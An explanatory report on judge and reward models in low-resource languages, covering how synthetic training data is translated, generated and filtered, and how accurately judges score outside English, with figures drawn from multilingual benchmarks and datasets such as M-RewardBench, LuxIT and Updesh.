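# Synthetic data, reward models and weak judges in low-resource languages

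## What is a judge model, and which languages count as low-resource?

A judge model is an AI model that people use to rate the quality of text. Developers of chat assistants use judges to filter out bad training data, compare answers, reward a model during training and grade the finished product, because they cost far less than human graders. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or few training datasets. The judge is usually a large language model (LLM) trained mostly on English, so it may misinterpret text in Yoruba or Lao, and developers rarely hire native speakers who could catch its mistakes. Researchers have only begun to study this problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reports that, of 650 computational linguistics papers that mention LLM judges, only 33 address multilingual or low-resource settings.

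### How developers train a chat model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a document plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. In the last stage, preference training, the model learns from verdicts on which responses are better. Researchers call the model the policy at this stage. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the verdicts come from people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when they come from another model.

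Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a pretraining mix that included public web text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic cleaned the data with methods that included automatic classification, then post-trained the model. The company also pays crowd workers for tasks that include "preference selection".

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer a Yoruba speaker's question about a child's fever. A judge model can be used at four points in this process.

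1. Filtering data. Another model writes a few thousand Yoruba answers to health questions, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps only the high scorers for SFT.
2. Labelling preferences. The judge reads two answers to the fever question and marks one as better. The prompt and the two marked responses make up a preference pair.
3. Giving rewards. The policy writes a fresh answer, the judge turns it into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like it become more or less likely.
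4. Evaluating the result. After training, the judge grades the model's answers on a test. Anthropic, for instance, had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, grade Fable 5.1's answers on a set of medical conversations.

A judge's errors in evaluation mislead the developer, while those at any of the other points can end up in the model itself. If the developer uses the same judge for training and evaluation, they may never discover these errors, because the judge will also give high scores to the behavior it wrongly rewarded in training.

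### Classifiers, generative judges and implicit rewards

A reward model is a judge that scores or ranks responses for preference training. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual test of reward models, sorts them into classifiers, generative reward models and implicit reward models.

A classifier reads a prompt with a response and puts out a single number, the reward. Developers usually build one from a language model by swapping the part that predicts the next word for a part that produces a score. They then train it on preference pairs, commonly with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings:

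P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If answers A and B to the fever question have rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the better answer. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 7 and 6 would also give 73%, and equal rewards would give 50%.

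Training adjusts the rewards so that the formula gives high probabilities to the answers marked as better. The size of each adjustment depends on how far the prediction was from the label. In the example, a label in favour of A raises A's reward relative to B's with a weight of 0.27 (1 minus 0.73), while a label in favour of B does the opposite with a weight of 0.73. If A is in fact the better answer, a mistaken label therefore moves the classifier almost three times as much as a correct one, which is one reason it matters who labels the pairs.

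A generative reward model is an LLM that writes its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. The developer can prompt an existing chat model ("Which of these answers is better?") or train one specially for judging. Prompting is useful in a low-resource language because it requires no preference data, but the model still has to understand the language.

Implicit reward models come out of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Afterwards anyone can read a reward off the result:

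r(response) = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the frozen copy)

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. The full expression has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula for two responses to the same prompt. A response that DPO made more likely therefore has a positive reward, and the trained policy can judge other models' answers.

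### How researchers measure a judge

The simplest measure of a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it picks the response marked as better. Guessing gives 50%, so a judge with 60% accuracy is only 10 points better than guessing. Gureja and colleagues explain that classifiers and implicit reward models score each response separately, and get the pair right if the response marked as better has the higher score.

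A pointwise score, such as 4 out of 5, rates one response on its own. A judge can be poor at pointwise scoring but still useful for comparisons, for example if it scores every response too high by the same amount. Conversely, a judge that gives nearly every answer a 4 may look close to the human average without helping the developer decide which answer to prefer.

Raw agreement with people can also make a judge look better than it is, and kappa corrects for that. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is full agreement. If a judge and a native speaker each approve 90% of answers, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

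*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents in English and ten other languages, reports high kappa between its judge's verdicts and human labels. On the cases that the judge actually had to decide, kappa ranged from 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in English and Chinese. These are well-resourced languages, and the judge only had to check an agent's text against a known correct action. The meaning of kappa also depends on whose verdicts are compared. Gureja and colleagues use it to compare a reward model's choices in English with its own choices in other languages, so a high value there means that the model is consistent, though it could be consistently wrong.

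Much of the data in low-resource languages starts out in English, so it can contain translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text. Such wording may be grammatical, but a native speaker wouldn't write it. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tried to keep translationese out of their test of facts about Nigeria by having speakers of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin write the questions in those languages before translating them into English.

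### Which languages count as low-resource

Many studies rely on a classification by Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets each language had. A labelled dataset is one to which people have added the answers a model should learn, such as the topic of each text. The researchers counted Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text, and entries in two large catalogues to measure labelled datasets.

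| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | Virtually no text or labelled data |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Fijian, Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | Some text, almost no labelled data |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | A small set of labelled datasets |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans | 28 | Much text, too little labelled data |
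| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 | Text comparable to class 5, less labelled data |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | Plenty of both |

Swahili is in class 2. Class 0, which has the least data, contains 88% of the languages and has about a billion speakers, so a study of "low-resource languages" that covers Swahili and Zulu is covering languages with more data than most.

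The classes are a rough guide, because they date from before chat assistants and count each dataset as one unit whatever its size. The number of Wikipedia articles is also a questionable measure of a language's resources. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 articles, fewer than Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa, yet Afolabi and colleagues found that models lose the least accuracy in it, probably because it derives from English. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for measuring text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of Wikipedia.

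*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, sorts languages into tiers using their share of Common Crawl and ratings of their digital and institutional support. It estimates that English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, while Fijian and Dzongkha make up 0.0001% each. Tagalog is in the lowest tier despite having some 80 million speakers, because so much of the Philippine internet is in English. Across the 29 languages other than English, translation quality correlates strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of Common Crawl share. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large web collection for training models in languages other than English.

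"Low-resource" also covers two different shortages. Some languages lack the text for pretraining, so a model never learns them well, and a judge built on that model has the same weakness. Others have plenty of text and lack only preference pairs and example answers for SFT. Norwegian, which researchers have used to test whether a model can become more fluent than its judge, is one of these. A pretrained model may write decent Norwegian even though nobody has assembled the data to make it a good Norwegian assistant. Joshi and colleagues' classes 3 and 4 reflect the same imbalance, but the labelled datasets they counted were mostly not made for chat models, so even a language in a fairly high class can have no preference data.

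### How far current models trail their own English

Most judges are chat models or descend from one, so a chat model's command of a language gives a first idea of how it might judge there. On exam questions the best models have nearly caught up with their English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's own English score:

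| Model | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

These are Anthropic's own tests, with the models set to reason at maximum effort. The best figures in an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* were 89.5% for Swahili and 78.9% for Yoruba. The gap in Yoruba has since shrunk from about 21% to under 2%, though the comparison is loose because the test set-up has changed. Outside testing of a somewhat older model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, fits the pattern. It scores 95 in English and averages 93 across a set of languages in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmark multilingüe de modelos de IA*. The set includes Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, according to the same firm's *All evaluations*.

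The bottom row of the table may matter more for judging than the top one. Judges have to read many answers, so people often choose a cheap model. Caciolai and colleagues required one that was open-weight (free to download and run) and light enough to grade their whole leaderboard. Such models tend to get worse much faster outside English. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of open models on a task where guessing scores 50%. The best scored almost 99% in the languages with the most resources, but all of them scored between 60% and 69% in those with the fewest. Post-trained versions did worse than pretrained ones, and the loss was larger in the lower resource tiers. *DeepSEA* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash's mathematics score fell only from 99.2 in English to 96.4 in low-resource Southeast Asian languages, while the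 scores of open-weight models dropped steeply.

Multiple-choice questions are also easier than open-ended ones. Afolabi and colleagues had models answer 100 questions about official statistics in their own words. On questions about Nigeria, switching from English to Yoruba lowered GPT-5.6 from 28% correct to 22%, Claude Opus 5 from 28% to 24% and Grok 4.6 from 29% to 19%. With 100 questions, the smaller of these drops could easily be chance. The open-weight models Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 fell from between 15% and 18% to between 2% and 5%, which is less likely to be chance. The models didn't know most of the Nigerian figures in English either, so the switch to Yoruba caused only a minority of the errors. They knew more about Britain and the United States, so their scores had further to fall. On matching questions about those countries, the average across eight models dropped from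 about 50% in English to 27% in Yoruba. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, was also the LLM judge that graded all of these answers, and no human checked its grades.

None of these tests measures whether a model can tell good Yoruba from bad, which is much of what a judge has to do. Burkert and colleagues came closer by asking over 50 models whether sentences were grammatical. They had linguists write sentences that depend on rules absent from English, such as vowel harmony in Finnish. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and models that translate competently often scored near zero. The linguists deliberately kept the sentences that current models find hardest, so the scores exaggerate how weak the models are on everyday text. The researchers also work for RWS, a company that sells language services, and their low-resource tier includes neither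 Yoruba nor Swahili. The models mostly let faulty sentences through and seldom flagged correct ones, which matters to anyone who wants to use such a model as a filter.

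## How is synthetic training data made for these languages, and where does a judge enter?

Synthetic training data is text that one model (the teacher) writes or translates to train another (the student). Few developers can afford to have native speakers write hundreds of thousands of example answers, so for low-resource languages they often use a teacher instead. The teacher can translate English data, write directly in the language, or work from a native text, and many projects combine these methods. A judge can then filter the results before the student trains on them, though some projects use only simple rules.

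### Translating English data

English has the largest supply of good prompts and responses, and some of this material, such as mathematics, hardly depends on culture. Developers have a model translate each item, then discard the failures and train on the rest. In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used this method to produce most of a dataset of 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to translate English puzzles, reading exercises and mathematics problems.

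They filtered the data with automatic rules instead of an LLM judge. A language identification program had to be at least 75% confident that the text was in the right language, and another rule removed overly repetitive text. These rules discarded less than 2% of most categories, but they caught some serious failures. In a separate set of translation exercises, the model often wrote Bengali instead of Assamese, a related language with the same script. The filters removed 17% of the exercises that translated from English.

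To check whether the translations kept their meaning, Chitale and colleagues had a model translate 4,096 samples per task and language back into English. They compared the results with the originals using ChrF, which scores overlap in short character sequences from 0 to 100. Hindi averages about 77 over the eight tasks and Odia about 58. Errors in either direction of translation could have lowered Odia's score. Back-translation is also a weak test of style, since a stiff, word-for-word translation may return to English more exactly than an idiomatic one.

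*Translate-R1* (2026), a method for teaching models when to use a translation tool, adds a judge to back-translation. The judge compares English with English, so it doesn't have to read the low-resource language. This is a sensible way around a weak judge, but it can't detect translationese in the Yoruba text because the judge is only given English.

Other projects give the judge much more influence, or none. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Google translation models. To make their training data, Gemini 2.5 Flash translates each of a million source texts per language pair twice. A quality-estimation model, which scores translations without a human reference, then helps to find the texts that would gain most from 128 attempts and picks one of those attempts for each. Picking one translation out of 128 pushes the data much further towards what the scorer rates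 highly than removing a few bad translations would. Gemini also filters the output for bad formatting and errors. *Kakugo* (2026), a project for training small models in low-resource languages, instead filters its translations with rules on format and length. It allows a translation to be up to 25 times as long as its source, because models need many more tokens (the fragments in which they process text) for rare scripts.

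Even an accurate translation keeps the original's content, so a Yoruba speaker may get advice written for an American. Systems that translate one sentence at a time also lose context, and translation errors can change a question's meaning. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) warns that more translated data isn't necessarily useful, and adds steps to assess translations and repair faulty ones. Translationese, the unnatural phrasing common in translated text, is harder to repair, and a student model that learns from it may become less fluent.

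### Having a teacher write in the language

A teacher can also answer prompts in the language itself, or generate both prompts and answers from a few examples. This avoids English wording but depends on the teacher's command of the language, which can vary widely.

Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, tested this before they generated 540 billion tokens of pretraining data in ten Indian languages. They had six models write each text directly in the language and also write it in English for translation. Human annotators, who didn't know which model had produced a text, rated grammar, faithfulness to the prompt, overall quality, factual accuracy and length from 1 to 5. These are the averages over the ten languages:

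| Model | Written directly | Written in English, then translated |
|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-2 | 3.43 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.26 | 3.27 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.15 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.13 | 2.80 |

Neither route is better overall, and the averages hide large differences between languages. Gemma 3 scored 4.24 when writing directly in Punjabi but only 1.20 in Odia. Manoj and colleagues therefore chose models and routes separately for each language. They used direct writing in nine of the ten languages, sometimes with several models. For Tamil they also went through English, and for Kannada they went only through English. They dropped Qwen 3 because it repeated sentences and Llama 4 because it produced unknown tokens, even though Llama 4 Maverick had the best average in the table.

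The researchers work for Krutrim, the company behind Krutrim-2, so it matters that the ratings were blind. The sample was probably small, because nearly all of the scores for individual languages are multiples of 0.1, as they would be if annotators rated about ten texts per model. A sample of that size is enough to rule out Gemma 3 for Odia, but not to tell whether a model scoring 3.4 is better than one scoring 3.2.

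Human ratings like these are rare, and developers often just pick the largest or best-known model as a teacher. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, tested whether that works. They compared ten teachers in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese, and built a "Polyglot Score" in four steps:

1. Each teacher produces 10,500 pairs of prompts and responses per language. For a third of them it invents both parts from examples, for a third it translates an English prompt and answers it, and for a third it answers an existing prompt in the language.
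2. The researchers measure the data in four ways. They calculate how varied the prompts are, how varied the responses are, and how predictable the responses are to the student's base model, which they take as a sign of fluency. An LLM judge, M-Prometheus 14B, also gives each response a mark from 1 to 5.
3. They train a student on the data and test its knowledge, its mathematics and its ability to pick the better of two chat responses. They express its progress as (student − base) / (reference − base), where the base is the untrained student and the reference is an existing chat model built from the same base. A value of 1 means that the student has caught up with the reference.
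4. They standardise the four data measures, average them, add the student's average progress and standardise the sum, so that 0 is an average result.

The judge affects the data half of the score, which also includes three measures that don't require a judge. A weak judge would therefore distort the ranking but wouldn't determine it.

Gemma 3 27B came first with 0.73, just ahead of Aya Expanse 32B with 0.71. Llama 3.1 70B came ninth with 0.14, behind even Gemma 3 4B. Neither size nor average benchmark performance significantly predicted the score. The result on size is weak because it rests on only nine models (OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4o mini, the tenth). Within the Gemma, Llama and Granite families, though, the larger model always beat the smaller one. The safer conclusion is that a large model from one company can be a worse teacher than a small one from another.

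The measurements of the data were more useful. A simple regression on them explained 66% of the variation in student progress in held-out cases. This could be somewhat optimistic, since each combination of teacher and language appears three times and the repeats could end up on both sides of the split. Miranda and colleagues also report that four combinations of these measurements capture 93% of the variance in the measurements themselves, not in student progress.

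The best method depended on the language and the teacher. In German, inventing both prompts and responses worked best for all three teachers tested. In Arabic and Indonesian it was not the best for any of them, perhaps because the examples that the teachers imitated were worse. All six languages are in class 3 or above in Joshi and colleagues' classification, and even among them scores rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.89), so teachers would presumably do worse in Yoruba or Lao.

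The researchers also tested their advice on Tagalog, a class 3 language. One of them, a native speaker, rated 50 examples from each of three teachers without knowing which teacher had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemma 3 27B scored 4.1 for fluency and 4.2 for cultural accuracy, GPT-4o mini scored 2.8 and 2.7, and Aya Expanse scored 2.5 and 3.3. The Polyglot Score correctly ranked Gemma first, but it placed Aya Expanse above GPT-4o mini, which was more fluent.

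*InstructLR* (2025), a framework for making instruction data, is based on the view that translation and direct writing both often fall short in low-resource languages. It combines the two and adds a small amount of human intervention.

### Starting from native text

A teacher model that writes without a source text can invent facts and may have little information about a small language community. Developers can reduce both problems by giving it a text by native writers. For example, the teacher can take a news article and write a question that the article answers, followed by the answer. The facts and much of the vocabulary then come from the article.

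For the part of Updesh that depends on culture and natural wording, Chitale and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B Wikipedia pages in the target languages and had it write dialogues, stories, summaries and questions. They also collected 26,800 items on Indian culture, such as festivals, food and architecture, as material for questions that take several steps to answer.

Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025), in *LuxIT*, generated instruction-tuning data from articles in Luxembourgish, which has about 600,000 speakers. They call the language low-resource because it lacks language tools and open datasets, especially for instruction tuning. After removing short and unsuitable texts, they had 16,558 Wikipedia articles and 66,776 articles from the news site RTL. They used DeepSeek-R1-0528 to generate three pairs of instructions and answers for each article, and had 245,624 pairs after removing broken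 outputs. No step required translation or parallel texts.

This route is limited by the native text available. Wikipedia and news articles are formal, so a student learns little from them about how people chat. Chitale and colleagues note that rural and minority customs may be missing from Wikipedia. The source text can also cause the teacher to write in the wrong language. Manoj and colleagues describe a model that wrote in Telugu instead of Gujarati when given a news article about the government of Telangana, a state where most people speak Telugu. Even with a native article as its source, the teacher can make grammatical errors in its answer.

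### How much a filter improves the data

All three routes produce some bad responses, and it is usually too expensive to have people read everything. Suppose that a teacher writes 1,000 responses, of which 600 are good, and a developer can filter them with one of two judges. The figures are invented:

| | Good responses passed | Bad responses passed | Total kept | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
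| No judge | 600 (100%) | 400 (100%) | 1,000 | 60% |
| Stronger judge | 540 (90%) | 80 (20%) | 620 | 87% |
| Weaker judge | 510 (85%) | 240 (60%) | 750 | 68% |

The judges pass almost the same share of good responses, but the weaker one passes more bad ones, so its filtering raises the share of good responses by only 8 percentage points. It also passes more responses in total, which a developer who sees only the pass rate could easily mistake for better data.

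To filter LuxIT, Valline and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score each pair from 1 to 3 for language, factual accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness, and they discarded every pair with a 1 on any criterion. The judge passed 92.6% of the pairs, but when three native speakers rated a random sample of 100 with the same rubric, only 69% passed by majority vote. If the speakers were right and the sample was typical, at most 75% of the filtered data is good, and the judge passed at least three quarters of the bad pairs.

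The marks by criterion make this look less like a failure to understand Luxembourgish:

| Criterion | People's mean | Judge's mean | Kappa between judge and people | Kappa among the three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2.24 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.84 | 2.40 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Following the instruction | 2.93 | 2.80 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 2.29 | 2.74 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

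On average, the judge was stricter than the people about facts, about as strict about language, and more lenient about helpfulness. The reported means and spreads imply that people gave the lowest mark for helpfulness to about 28 of the 100 pairs and the lowest mark for language to about 7. Over the whole dataset, the judge gave the lowest mark for helpfulness to 0.1% of pairs and for language to 2.8%. Most of the gap in pass rates therefore comes from dull or useless questions, which a judge might also pass in English. Although the average marks for language were similar, a kappa of 0.12 suggests that the judge mostly didn't find the same language errors as the people.

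The judge's rubric also required it to assess whether answers were accurate according to the source text, but its prompt didn't include that text. The annotators didn't see it either. Valline and colleagues acknowledge that a fluent and plausible answer that contradicts the source text could pass both checks.

BhashaKritika's main quality judge is a small classifier, which needs much less compute than an LLM. Manoj and colleagues trained it on 384,000 texts that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had labelled as high or low quality. It reached 98.9% accuracy on a test set, but this measures how well it reproduces such labels, not whether native speakers would agree with them. The test set covers only ten languages, and only four of those have both good and bad texts. All 10,243 Punjabi texts are bad, for instance, so a classifier that rejected everything in Punjabi would get a perfect score in that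 language.

The classifier may have partly learned to recognise languages instead of quality. It flagged 21% of the generated Punjabi texts and 0.2% of the Bengali ones as low quality, although human annotators had given most models higher marks for writing directly in Punjabi than in Bengali. In its training data, bad Punjabi texts outnumber good ones by more than five to one, while Bengali has equal numbers of each. Manoj and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the Punjabi texts in the final dataset may have been worse than those that people rated.

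### When related models write, filter and grade

A developer might try to fix a weak filter by adding a second judge. In the invented example, a second judge with the same pass rates as the weaker one would raise the share of good responses from 68% to 75% if the two make their mistakes independently. It would have no effect if they make the same mistakes.

A teacher and a judge are most likely to make the same mistakes when they are related models. If a teacher habitually uses a German word where Luxembourgish has its own, a judge built on the same model will probably accept it. The student then learns the German word, and the same judge won't catch it when grading the student. Both checks rely on the same knowledge of Luxembourgish that produced the mistake.

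A judge can also favour students that learned from a teacher related to it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures this bias with a score that averages 23.6% when judge and teacher are the same model, 8.9% when they belong to the same series, and 2.8% when they belong to different series in the same family. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found a related bias in translation from the low-resource languages Aymara and Bemba into English. Models had an advantage on tests whose source texts they had written. This was partly because each model's texts were too similar, and more varied texts reduced the bias without removing it.

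A judge's bias toward models from its own company doesn't necessarily change the outcome. *CoEval* (2026) ranks models with a panel of judges from several companies. When it excluded every judge from the same company as the model being tested, no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016. But the panel was already diverse, and the tests weren't about low-resource languages.

The projects above differ in how well they avoid the problem. In LuxIT, a DeepSeek model wrote the data and an OpenAI model judged it. BhashaKritika took quality labels from Gemini and some of its text from Gemma, both Google models. In TranslateGemma, Gemini wrote translations and also filtered them. Chitale and colleagues used models from different companies to write and to judge, but used GPT-4o both to rate a sample of the data and to compare the finished student models.

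Using models from different companies reduces favouritism, but the models may still have the same gaps. If all of them were trained on little Assamese, they may all overlook the same Bengali word in an Assamese sentence. Only an outside source, such as a native speaker or a dictionary, can provide a check that is completely independent of the models.

### Do high ratings show good data or a lenient judge?

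Updesh has some of the highest ratings of any of these datasets. Native speakers of Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi rated 2,000 items from the part based on Wikipedia. They scored criteria such as fluency from 0 to 2, and only 27 of about 10,000 scores were zeros. Chitale and colleagues conclude that the quality is uniformly high.

GPT-4o rated the same items. It gave the same mark as the people 96–98% of the time on toxicity, but only 45–60% of the time on fluency and on whether characters in a dialogue stayed consistent. The agreement on toxicity is weak evidence that GPT-4o can judge it, because the prompts were harmless and there was almost nothing toxic to find. On fluency, the people consistently gave the top mark, so most of the disagreements must be cases where GPT-4o gave a lower one. LLM judges in low-resource languages are often too lenient, but here GPT-4o was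 stricter than the people. Either it penalized faults that weren't there or the people overlooked real ones.

We can't tell which from the ratings, because ten thousand marks for 2,000 items is about one mark per item and criterion, too few to show whether two native speakers would have agreed. LuxIT's three annotators did rate the same items, and they barely agreed with each other. Their kappa on factual accuracy was −0.02, partly because they almost always gave the top mark, which lowers kappa even when raters agree. But they used a wider range of marks for language and helpfulness, and those kappas were still only 0.24 and 0.09. Valline and colleagues blame a vague rubric and recommend training annotators together first. The 69% pass rate is therefore an unreliable standard for measuring the judge.

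High ratings would be more informative if the raters had shown that they could also give low ones. Manoj and colleagues' annotators showed this by giving Gemma 3 a 1.2 in Odia and a 4.2 in Punjabi, as did the Tagalog speaker who distinguished between three teachers without knowing their names. The Updesh and LuxIT researchers could have tested their raters by mixing in texts with deliberate errors and texts by native writers. If a judge or annotator gives all of these top marks, the ratings don't measure the quality of the data. Neither project reports such a test.

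Another way to check the data is to train a student model on it, and the results are fairly encouraging. Valline and colleagues trained 14 small models on LuxIT, and 12 of them improved on official Luxembourgish language exams. The average gain across all 14 was 5.4 percentage points, even though two very small models lost 14 and 22 points. Vocabulary and conversation improved most and grammar least. On five other language tasks, 9 of the 14 improved. Chitale and colleagues measured overlap with reference texts instead of using an LLM judge, and found that two models translated and summarised better when trained on Updesh than when trained on three older datasets.

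They also trained on the two parts of Updesh separately. Training on only the translated part lowered one student model's writing score from 29 to 2, while training on only the part based on Wikipedia raised it from 29 to 32. They take this as evidence against simple translation. But the translated part consists of mathematics, puzzles and multiple-choice questions, while the other part includes translation and summarisation, which are the tasks the test measured, so the type of task could explain much of the difference.

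BhashaKritika simulated a low-resource language and found that a small model did about as well when trained on synthetic text as on repeated web text. This result is hard to interpret because both versions scored about the same as guessing on all six tests.

The gains from LuxIT and Updesh show that data of uncertain quality can be useful, but not how much the judge helped. Valline and colleagues didn't train a student on the 18,117 pairs that GPT-5-mini rejected, or on the full unfiltered set, so the students might have done just as well without a judge.

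## How accurate are reward models outside English?

On M-RewardBench, a widely used multilingual test, the best reward models' accuracy in other languages is now within about two percentage points of their accuracy in English. But nearly all of the test's pairs were translated from English, and its languages all have a fair amount of data. In four Indian languages with less data, two open reward models did little better than guessing. There seem to be no measurements for most of the world's languages.

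### A test translated from English

M-RewardBench is based on RewardBench, an English test with 2,985 preference pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate these pairs into 23 languages, counting Chinese twice because of its two scripts. People then checked the translations, and the researchers removed prompts that make sense only in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". They also removed some programming tasks that are hard to translate by machine, which left 2,869 pairs per language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a later paper on how judges' scores shift between languages, wrongly describes the test as fully translated by professionals.

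Translation can make the better response in a pair worse, so the researchers also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose the better response in a sample of translated pairs. The speakers agreed with the original English label 80–87% of the time before the researchers filtered and refined the data, and 94–98% of the time afterwards.

The second figure is not fully independent. In most of the disagreements, an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors and discussed them with the annotators. The final agreement therefore shows that the translations preserved what RewardBench tests, but not that Spanish speakers would have had the same preferences without these discussions.

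### Scores in 2024

Gureja and colleagues tested more than 20 reward models in 2024, and all of them did worse on the multilingual M-RewardBench than on the English RewardBench. Scores for generative reward models, which write their judgments as text, fell 3% on average and 6% at worst. Scores for classifiers and implicit reward models each fell over 8% on average and over 13% at worst. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest multilingual average, at 83.5%, and the weakest model scored 53.3%.

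The comparison between types is partly a comparison between sizes, because the generative models included GPT-4 and several open models with 70 billion parameters or more. But size doesn't explain the whole difference, since Gemma 2 9B, a small generative model, lost less than a point on chat, while a classifier of similar size lost 21 points.

These are the average drops in percentage points for the ten models with the best multilingual scores, calculated from the researchers' figures for each model:

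| Category | Seven generative models | Three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Chat-Hard (trickier pairs) | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Across all ten models, the drop is about 6 points in each of the first three categories and 2 in reasoning. Reasoning probably drops least because it consists of mathematics and programming, where a judge can often find the mistake in the numbers or code without reading much of the surrounding text.

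Accuracy also varies by language. In the full results for 23 models, the mean ranges from 64% in Persian to 70% in Portuguese, with Hebrew, Hindi and Greek just above Persian. (The paper's text gives Arabic as the lowest, which doesn't match its table.) Persian and Hindi are in class 4 of Joshi and colleagues' classification, yet both score lower than Indonesian, a class 3 language with a mean of 69%. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, unlike the four lowest-scoring languages, so script may matter as well as the amount of data. Gureja and colleagues likewise found the highest accuracy in languages with Latin and Cyrillic scripts.

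Accuracy varies across languages much more for some judges than for others. GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged from 82% in Persian to 85% in French. Tülu 2.5 13B, a classifier, scored 75% in Portuguese but only 56% in Hindi. A developer who saw only its multilingual average of 67% wouldn't know that it was close to guessing in Hindi.

### Scores since then

Reward models have improved a lot since 2024. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of generative judges trained on 72 languages and compared them with many other models. The table gives some of the results as percentages. Two other tests, MM-Eval and IndoPref, rely less on translation.

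| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| RM-R1-14B | 88.5 | 85.5 | 74.1 | 66.4 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 79.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 48.2 |
| Prometheus-7B v2.0 | 72.1 | 67.3 | 60.9 | 57.4 |

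The four best judges on M-RewardBench score within two points of their English results. Even Qwen3-14B, a general chat model with no special training as a judge, scores only 1.3 points lower than in English. The comparison isn't exact because the English test includes the pairs that Gureja and colleagues removed, but they make up only about 4% of the total.

Newer results are slightly better. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports an average of 90.8% on M-RewardBench for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight chat model used as a judge. This is seven points above GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reward model, reaches 88.2%, although its preference training was only in English.

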